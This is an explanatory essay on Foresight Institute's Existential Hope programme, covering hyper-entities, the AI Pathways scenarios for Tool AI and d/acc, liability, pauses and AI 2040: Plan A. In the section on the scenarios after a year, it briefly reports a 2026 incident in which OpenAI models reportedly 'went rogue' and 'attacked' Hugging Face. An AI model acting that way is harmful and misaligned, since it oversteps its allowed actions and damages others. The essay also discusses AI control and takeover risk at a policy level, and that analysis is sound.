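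The programme's meme prize requires far less detail. *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* (elte, 2025), which announced the first prize in September 2025, complained that the best-known images of the future are dystopian, from *1984* to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. For the second $10,000 prize, Existential Hope accepted images, videos under two minutes and short texts until 1 November 2026. The criteria were clarity, optimism and accuracy, creativity, and how widely people would share the entry. Staff were to choose the finalists, and Foresight's community would vote for a winner, due in mid-November.

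The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* lists the hackathon, the Udemy course and AI Pathways among its projects. It does not list the meme prize, although the institute's general grants to the programme may have helped pay for the prize.

### Hyper-entities

Worldbuilders need things to put in their worlds, and the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks the supply is poor. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he coined the term "hyper-entity" for an imagined future object or class of objects, such as a city on Mars, a space elevator or a world government. Lasers and the contraceptive pill were hyper-entities until people made them. Dragons are not hyper-entities, because nobody expects them in the future, but a genetically engineered dragon would be one.

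Nielsen's main example is AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Nielsen met people in San Francisco who had organised their careers and companies around it before it existed. A hyper-entity helps strangers coordinate by giving them the same goal, so the ideas available to people influence which futures they pursue. Nielsen wonders what would happen if as many talented people believed as strongly in something else, such as an interface between computers and the immune system.

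In August 2025 Nielsen discussed the idea with the programme's hosts in *Michael Nielsen on Hyper-entities, Tools for Thought, and Wise Optimism*, a 70-minute podcast interview. The episode notes link to the programme's own catalogue. In *Hyper-Entities*, Petrini and Erkers chose the catalogue's 39 entries, in nine groups, from more than 300 candidates. The candidates came from Foresight's podcast transcripts, research essays and worlds submitted to its gallery.

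The catalogue defines hyper-entities more narrowly than Nielsen does. Petrini and Erkers require a hyper-entity to be already changing how people coordinate, invest and talk about the future. Nielsen had deliberately left this out. He is concerned with what the object would do and how, and it may have no social influence at all. He contrasts hyper-entities with "hyperstitions", the philosopher Nick Land's term for ideas that become real because people believe in them, and the catalogue's definition is closer to Land's idea.

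The difference affects which ideas are selected. One version of the scoring gave each candidate up to three points on nine scales and required at least 18 of the 27 points. Four of the scales measured existing influence, such as how much money the idea attracts and how many organisations coordinate around it. A plausible, original and carefully designed idea that nobody had taken up would fail, because it could score at most 15. The method can find ideas that are gaining momentum, but Nielsen complained about a shortage of new ones.

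In a later version, Foresight Institute used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to score entities drawn from 109 sources. Each entity gets up to five points for its potential to transform its field, and up to five on each of four scales for d/acc, the idea of favouring technologies that are defensive, decentralised and democratic. The fourth scale measures whether the entity would speed up defence more than attack.

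These scores depend heavily on a technology's details. Hannu Rajaniemi, a biotech founder who judged the hackathon, has proposed an immune-computer interface, in which sensors would detect germs around a person and adjust the immune response. Nielsen warns that such a device could become a means of attack or control, and suggests that open-source, decentralised versions may be safer. The name "immune-computer interface" doesn't specify which version Claude should score, and the results could differ widely. In an invented example, an open version might score 4 for democracy, 5 for decentralisation, 5 for defence and 4 for speeding up defence over attack, a total of 18 out of 20, while a version controlled by one company might score 1, 1, 3 and 3, a total of 8.

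Adding up the scores can also hide a fatal flaw. A technology with full marks on three scales and none for defence would total 15, while one with 3, 4, 3 and 4 would total 14. The scores are useful for sorting a long list and for showing where people disagree with them, but they do not estimate whether anyone can build a technology, what it would cost or how much good it would do. Because the candidates come from Foresight's own guests, essays and entrants, the catalogue mostly records what people around Foresight already find exciting.

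### Does picturing a good future help to build it?

The programme's argument for this work has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Public attention goes mostly to threats.
2. People cannot build what they cannot imagine.
3. Detailed pictures of good futures change what people work on.
4. So making such pictures improves the odds of a good future.

There is some evidence that threats attract more attention. *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (2019), by Stuart Soroka, Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir, measured people's physical reactions to television news in 17 countries. On average, negative stories produced stronger reactions, although individuals varied a great deal. But hopeful visions of AI are also common. Nielsen lists recent ones by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and by the investor Marc Andreessen, all of whom have a stake in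 AI. Detailed descriptions of a good future by people without such a stake seem scarcer.

The claim about imagination is true of some inventions. Alan Turing described thinking machines long before anyone could build them, and Ted Nelson's ideas about linked documents influenced the web that Tim Berners-Lee later built. Nielsen stresses that the person who thinks of something often lacks the skills to make it. But his podcast interview covers important accidental discoveries too. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, was not looking for X-rays when he found them. Imagination probably matters most for projects that need many people to agree on a goal beforehand, such as a new international institution.

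Good ideas are hard to produce. Nielsen has tried to design fundamentally new tools and says the work makes theoretical physics "seem easy". He expects basic science to remain the deepest source of hyper-entities. A 90-minute course is unlikely to produce many, though it could help people think more carefully about the ones that already exist.

The claim that pictures change what people do has the most relevant research, but the results conflict. *Self-relevant scenarios as mediators of likelihood estimates and compliance* (1982), by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, compared homeowners who were told about the benefits of cable television with others who were asked to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. But subscribing was easy, and the homeowners knew exactly how.

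Imagining a good outcome can have a different effect when the goal is harder. Gabriele Oettingen and Doris Mayer's *The motivating function of thinking about the future* (2002) followed university graduates looking for work, among other groups. Graduates who expected to succeed did better, but those who had more positive fantasies about success sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less two years later. These results are correlations, but Heather Barry Kappes and Oettingen's *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* (2011) found similar effects in experiments. Students who were asked to fantasise about the coming week going wonderfully felt less energetic and reported getting less done that week.

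Oettingen's remedy is "mental contrasting", in which people picture what they want and then the obstacles in the way. Julian Fernando and colleagues tested something similar for whole societies in *Functions of Utopia* (2018). Asking people to think about an ideal society made them more willing to criticise and change their own, and the effect seemed to depend on comparing the two. This supports the worldbuilding the programme teaches, since entrants have to include conflict and a path from the present. It gives less support to the meme prize, because a single image of a wonderful future has little room for obstacles.

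Mental contrasting increases effort when people think success is likely, but reduces it when they think success is unlikely. Someone who pictures a world without disease and then considers the obstacles may sensibly decide to do something else. Backcasting could help by replacing the distant goal with a first step that one person can take.

The content of the picture may matter as well. In *Collective Futures* (2013), Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as successful action on climate change. Support for a change was most consistently linked to whether people expected it to make others warmer and more moral. Expectations about technology and economic development were less reliable predictors. If the same is true of AI, a world's description of how people treat each other may motivate more people than its description of the technology.

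Even if pictures of the future change people's work, the argument also depends on the new work making a good outcome more likely. This cannot be taken for granted, because AGI is Nielsen's best example of a shared vision attracting money and talent, and he also thinks that superhuman AI could make it much easier to cause a catastrophe. Judging visions by how hopeful they are would not have ruled out AGI, since many of the people who pursue it find it extremely hopeful.

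Threats can also inspire useful work, as when the danger to the ozone layer led governments to sign the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals responsible. Nielsen sees a pattern in such successes of people responding better when they expect a worse threat. But he also credits Christine Peterson, Foresight's co-founder, with the warning that people who imagine only bad futures will probably get them. The two views are compatible if fear helps people decide what to stop and hope helps them choose what to build instead, such as substitutes for the banned chemicals.

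There appears to be no published evaluation of what the programme's courses and prizes have changed. One learner commented on the launch announcement that creating a vision of the future "felt really empowering", but Oettingen's research is a reason not to count that feeling as an outcome. A fairer test would allocate course places by lottery and check a year later whether the people who got a place had changed their work more than those who did not.

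Published criticism of the programme also seems scarce. The most pointed relevant objection comes from Nielsen, who does not name Foresight. He compares some of Silicon Valley's demand for optimistic stories to Soviet propaganda, and says the people calling for these stories treat visions as something they can buy by the tonne. Yet he would consider helping to organise a prize for visions of the future. He objects to visions that lack a deep understanding of what is possible, and a prize can guard against those only if its judges know enough to reject an attractive world that could not work.

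## AI Pathways: two scenarios for AI by 2035

In August 2025 the programme applied its worldbuilding to AI with *AI Pathways*, which presents two scenarios of how the world could look by 2035. In one, companies build powerful but controllable systems, known as Tool AI, and people get many of the benefits they hope for from AGI without anyone building it. In the other, named after d/acc, many communities and organisations develop technology from the bottom up and prioritise defence. Linda Petrini, who also co-wrote the catalogue of hyper-entities, and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios, drawing on interviews with experts and several rounds of feedback.

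Thirteen people contributed to each report. The Tool AI group included the economist Anton Korinek and Owen Cotton-Barratt, co-author of the 2015 paper on existential hope. The d/acc group included the economist Glen Weyl, Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson of Foresight, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Foresight Institute called the scenarios "not predictions or endorsements" when it announced the project on the forum LessWrong, and the contributors did not necessarily agree with the results. Petrini and Erkers chose these two futures because people often mention them but rarely work them out in practical detail.

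### Tool AI

An AI tool leaves the decisions to its user. A chemist might use one to predict which of a thousand molecules is most likely to block a protein, and then decide which to make. An agent given the goal of blocking the protein would choose the molecules, order the ingredients, run the tests and change its plan when they failed. The tool and the agent could be equally good at chemistry. In the Tool AI scenario, developers focus on building tools, often narrow ones, to speed up research without replacing human judgement.

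The physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of the contributors, makes a much longer case for this path in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which calls for blocking the development of AGI and superintelligence. He distinguishes three properties of AI: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems that combine two of them are more widely useful but riskier, and need a lot of management. He would forbid systems that combine all three at a high level. This would still permit intelligent, general "oracles" that only answer questions, as well as narrow systems and general systems that do not exceed human ability. Aguirre acknowledges that a tool such as a chainsaw can injure its owner, but contrasts it with a pet tiger, which might decide to do so.

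A programmer can easily turn an oracle into an agent by writing software that carries out its answers and reports the results back to it. A rule about which systems companies may train would not prevent this, so the limits would also have to cover how people use trained systems.

Competition is a bigger difficulty, because a company or country that stops at tools may lose to one that goes further. Aguirre describes one possible government response in *Example implementation of a gate closure*, an appendix to the essay. The US would ask every company that is based there, does business there or uses chips made there to stop any training run above 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and to run finished systems at no more than 10²⁰ operations per second. It would press other countries to take similar steps and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused. Official oversight and licensing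 would follow within about a year.

Operations are fairly easy to count but only a rough measure of what a system can do. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a training run at the limit could match one that once needed eight times as much computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. The threat to lift the pause would work only on governments that fear an open race. A government that expects to win one, or to cheat undetected, has little reason to give way.

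### What liability can do

In Foresight Institute's *Tools or Agents?*, a 47-minute podcast episode released on 22 August 2025, the programme's hosts asked Aguirre to look for weaknesses in the scenario. They discussed how incentives, liability and design choices could lead companies to build AI that empowers people instead of replacing them. In his essay, Aguirre favours strict liability for the most dangerous systems, which means that a developer pays for the harm its system does even if the developer was not careless. Developers of more limited systems would face lighter rules.

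Strict liability could change which product a company builds. Suppose a company can earn 100 from a harmless tool or 120 from an agent, and the agent has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 5,000. If victims bear the cost, the company builds the agent. Under strict liability, it must expect to pay 0.01 × 5,000 = 50, so the agent is worth only 70 and the company builds the tool. Regulators don't have to define an agent for this to work, and the company has a reason to look for dangers that only its own engineers could find.

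But a company can't pay more than it has. If its assets are worth 1,000, its expected payment falls to 10, so the agent is worth 110 and the company builds it after all. Compulsory insurance would help with damage that insurers can cover. No similar remedy exists for a catastrophe that leaves no court to award damages, which is the danger Aguirre worries about most. When Spencer Greenberg asked him on the Clearer Thinking podcast whether superintelligent AI could be safe, he replied, "I hope so, but I fear maybe not."

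Liability therefore seems a good way to discourage ordinary harm but a poor substitute for limits on the most powerful systems. Aguirre seems to agree. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)* (May 2026), he argued for liability together with restrictions on access, external guardrails and international cooperation.

### Who owns the tools

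Tools can replace workers without being agents. If one accountant with good software can do the work of five, four may lose their jobs even though a person still makes every decision. Petrini and Erkers respond with national and regional capital dividend funds, which would own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens. They expect some poverty to remain.

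A commenter on Foresight Institute's launch post for the project on the Effective Altruism Forum considered these funds very important, because people who lose their wages could still have income and influence as owners. Their influence would depend on who holds the shares. Petrini and Erkers call the arrangement "universal basic capital". Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* uses that term for a policy in which the government gives people assets of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them, and distinguishes it from a sovereign wealth fund, whose assets belong to the government. The scenario's funds look more like sovereign wealth funds. Citizens would receive the dividends, but whoever ran the fund would vote the shares, and a later government could cut the payments.

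The funds would also have to be very large. Paying 340 million Americans $10,000 a year would take $3.4 trillion in dividends. At a payout of 4% a year, the funds would need $85 trillion in assets, more than the US stock market was worth in 2025. The plan is affordable only if AI makes companies far more valuable and the public acquires its stake before most of that increase in value.

The commenter was more hopeful about poverty and expected automating office work to increase demand for physical jobs, at least until robots could do them. That may happen, but former office workers would compete for those jobs, which would hold wages down.

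### d/acc

Buterin introduced d/acc in 2023 as an alternative to speeding up every technology equally. He wanted faster progress on technologies that protect people from attacks, such as clean indoor air, software that is hard to hack and better ways to check claims online, without putting one authority in charge. Petrini and Erkers thought the idea had remained abstract, and tried to show what daily life might look like if it succeeded.

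Much of their scenario concerns local infrastructure. Neighbourhoods have microgrids of solar panels and batteries, which make money by trading electricity and helping to stabilise the main grid. If the main grid fails, a microgrid disconnects at once and keeps supplying power. AI predicts demand and shifts the load between power stations, community batteries and electric cars. Container farms and seed co-operatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their time between universities, companies, open-source projects and prediction markets that test findings, so no single institution can end their careers. People coordinate from the bottom up, using systems that protect their privacy.

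The same commenter objected that batteries are far too expensive for storing days' worth of electricity. Much of the problem is that the extra capacity would rarely be used. A battery that costs $200 per kilowatt-hour of capacity and lasts 15 years stores electricity for about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour if it is filled and emptied every day. Capacity needed only twice a year, during long blackouts, would be used 30 times in those 15 years, which raises the cost to nearly $7 per kilowatt-hour. The commenter suggested pumped hydropower or compressed air at large scale, and perhaps liquefied air at smaller scale.

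This also limits how far microgrids can pay for themselves, as Petrini and Erkers hope they will. Trading electricity can finance the first few hours of storage, but hardly enough to last into a third day. Communities that sell their stored electricity at the evening peak also have none left if the grid then fails, so they would have to give up some revenue to keep a reserve.

Container farms face a similar objection if they use artificial light, which the commenter called very inefficient. A person needs about 2.7 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day. If lamps turn half of their electricity into light, and crops turn 3% of that light into food, feeding one person takes about 180 kilowatt-hours a day, around six times what an average American home uses. Petrini and Erkers want these farms only as a supplement, and the farms could supply some fresh vegetables. But stored grain would be a much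 cheaper emergency reserve and would not depend on electricity.

Under the heading "Resilience Inequality", Petrini and Erkers acknowledge that rich communities would have several days of backup power while poorer regions would remain vulnerable when the grid fails. The battery arithmetic suggests that this would be hard to avoid, because the market pays for the hours of storage that everyone uses, and only communities with money to spare can buy the rest. This scenario of democratic technology therefore seems to need a lot of public spending, probably by the central governments it otherwise relies on less.

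### Decentralisation and misuse

Spreading AI widely makes it harder for one company or government to dominate, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent. Early in *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, developers release some models openly, and anyone can adapt them for a specialised industry. Criminals can also remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

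Supporters of d/acc answer that better defences can make misuse less dangerous. This is more convincing for some threats than others. A software company can send a security fix to a billion devices in a day, whereas protecting people from a new virus may take vaccines, filters and months of work in every country. Defenders are also at a disadvantage because an attacker needs only one weakness.

The argument becomes harder still with superintelligence. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends badly, argued that the world could perhaps tolerate misaligned AI systems as long as the most powerful ones were aligned. If so, decentralised defence depends on someone first making the strongest systems safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, including a page on d/acc technologies that people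 could start building now. The AI Pathways report partly meets that challenge.

In January 2025, Bitcoinist reported, Buterin called for liability and regulatory safeguards as well as protective technology and openness. He also considered a way to pause most of the world's large-scale AI computing for a year or two in an emergency. Such a pause would need a body with the authority to impose it, which fits awkwardly with his distrust of central control.

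Erkers discussed these trade-offs and the possibility of combining the pathways in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). A combination seems better than either pathway alone. Governments could restrict the few largest training runs, which need huge, conspicuous data centres, and leave smaller systems to everyone else. However, the line between the two would move as training became more efficient, and each move would either give governments more power or let dangerous systems spread further.

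### An interim stage or a destination

According to Petrini and Erkers, nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The commenter found this surprising. Banning AI agents had won little support in the commenter's own survey on LessWrong, and only one vote out of 39 in another on the Effective Altruism Forum.

The figures contradict each other less than they seem to. As the commenter acknowledged, the surveys implied a permanent ban, which is much more drastic than a preference for the next few years. Neither group represents general opinion either, since Petrini and Erkers chose whom to interview, and the other group was forum readers who happened to vote. Erkers replied that the experts had mostly seen Tool AI as an interim solution that would preserve "option value", because society could learn to live with tools, prepare for AGI, and still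 build it later.

Waiting has option value only if others wait too. Suppose a good outcome from AGI is worth 100 and a bad one 0, and that AGI would go well with 60% probability if companies built it now, so building it now is worth 60. Ten years of preparation would raise the probability to 80%, but delaying the benefits would subtract 5, so waiting is worth 75. If somebody breaks the agreement to wait and builds AGI in secret, the probability drops to 40%, and waiting is worth only 35. With a probability *q* of cheating, the expected value of waiting is 75 − 40*q*, which is more than 60 only if *q* is below 37.5%.

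Anyone who expects more cheating than that should reject the pause, even if they agree the world is unprepared. Someone who thinks AGI built now would probably go badly should accept a much greater risk of cheating. The disagreement is therefore more about how dangerous AGI is and whether people can enforce a limit than about whether tools are attractive.

Erkers's version also differs from Aguirre's in being temporary, so it needs an agreed test for when to end it, such as whether there are reliable methods for checking what an AI system is trying to do. Without a test, companies will claim every year that the world is ready, and opponents will always disagree.

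### The scenarios after a year

The Tool AI scenario depended mainly on developers scaling up tools and leaving agents limited, which they have not done so far. By December 2026, companies were selling AI agents that carry out long tasks alone or in teams. Even in science, where the case for tools looked strongest, the British agency ARIA was funding AI systems that run their own experiments.

The change has brought some of the trouble that supporters of tool AI feared. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) describes the alarm after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models were said to have "gone rogue" and "attacked" Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper rejects predictions of an imminent AI apocalypse and argues that reckless expansion by AI companies is the greater threat. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,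 called on the industry to "pace the frontier". In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law.

Amodei's proposal resembles Erkers's interim stage more than Aguirre's closed gate, since it still aims to build beneficial AGI, only more carefully. A weaker form of Tool AI also remains possible, in which companies confine agents to particular tasks, require a person to approve important actions, and accept liability for what the agents do. Aguirre's scheme allows autonomous systems if they are narrow enough. Governments could still set up capital funds and cap future training runs, but they would find it much harder to withdraw agents that businesses already depend on or open models that people have already copied.

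The growth of agents strengthens d/acc's case for better cyber defence, but does not make the defenders any more likely to be decentralised. The companies with the best attacking systems may also have the best defensive ones.

Foresight also worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions about key milestones in both scenarios. A $5,000 prize went to the eight people who wrote the best comments on the questions. Judging comments made sense because few forecasts about the coming decade could have proved right or wrong in three months. The competition ended in November 2025, but forecasting stays open until 2030, five years before the scenarios end.

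A forecast of a milestone also can't show by itself whether a pathway would work. Suppose governments have a 10% chance of limiting AI to tools, and some medical advance has a 60% chance if they do and a 20% chance if they don't. Forecasters should then give the advance a 24% chance (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 20%). That figure is low mostly because governments are unlikely to act, and it doesn't show that acting would triple the chance. Asking forecasters for both conditional probabilities would show the difference, although only one could be checked against events.

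### A rival that recommends one path

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, released a positive scenario of its own, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It starts from the view that the current AI race will probably end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence is delayed from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Both countries accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the threat of losing their AI hardware deters them from cheating.

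Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". They do predict what would happen if governments adopted it, so they are easier to criticise than Petrini and Erkers, who describe two possibilities and leave readers to choose. They also compare Plan A with four alternatives and provide supplements on verification, covert projects and the economy.

Plan A combines parts of both Foresight pathways. It spreads AI among many companies and countries, as in d/acc, but depends on a treaty between two powerful governments. It delays the most dangerous systems, as an interim Tool AI stage would, but still aims to build superintelligence. Someone who shares Aguirre's doubt that superintelligence can be safe would have to ask what the extra decade is for. Under Plan A, developers use that time to advance slowly and in public, so that others can see the dangers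 and enforce limits.

AI Futures Project defends its method, "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out in detail how a policy would succeed and seeing where the story becomes hard to believe. This is a stricter use of worldbuilding than asking whether a future is hopeful and coherent. For Tool AI, it would mean explaining which government acts first, why its rivals follow, and what happens when a company is caught running a forbidden agent.

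Plan A also has weak points under this test. One reader admired its detail but objected that it assumes political leaders will have accepted the AI safety community's view of the race by 2028. The reader also asked why the US government, once convinced that superintelligence was so dangerous, wouldn't take over the companies developing it. The second objection is serious because a government takeover could concentrate power in much the way Plan A is designed to prevent.
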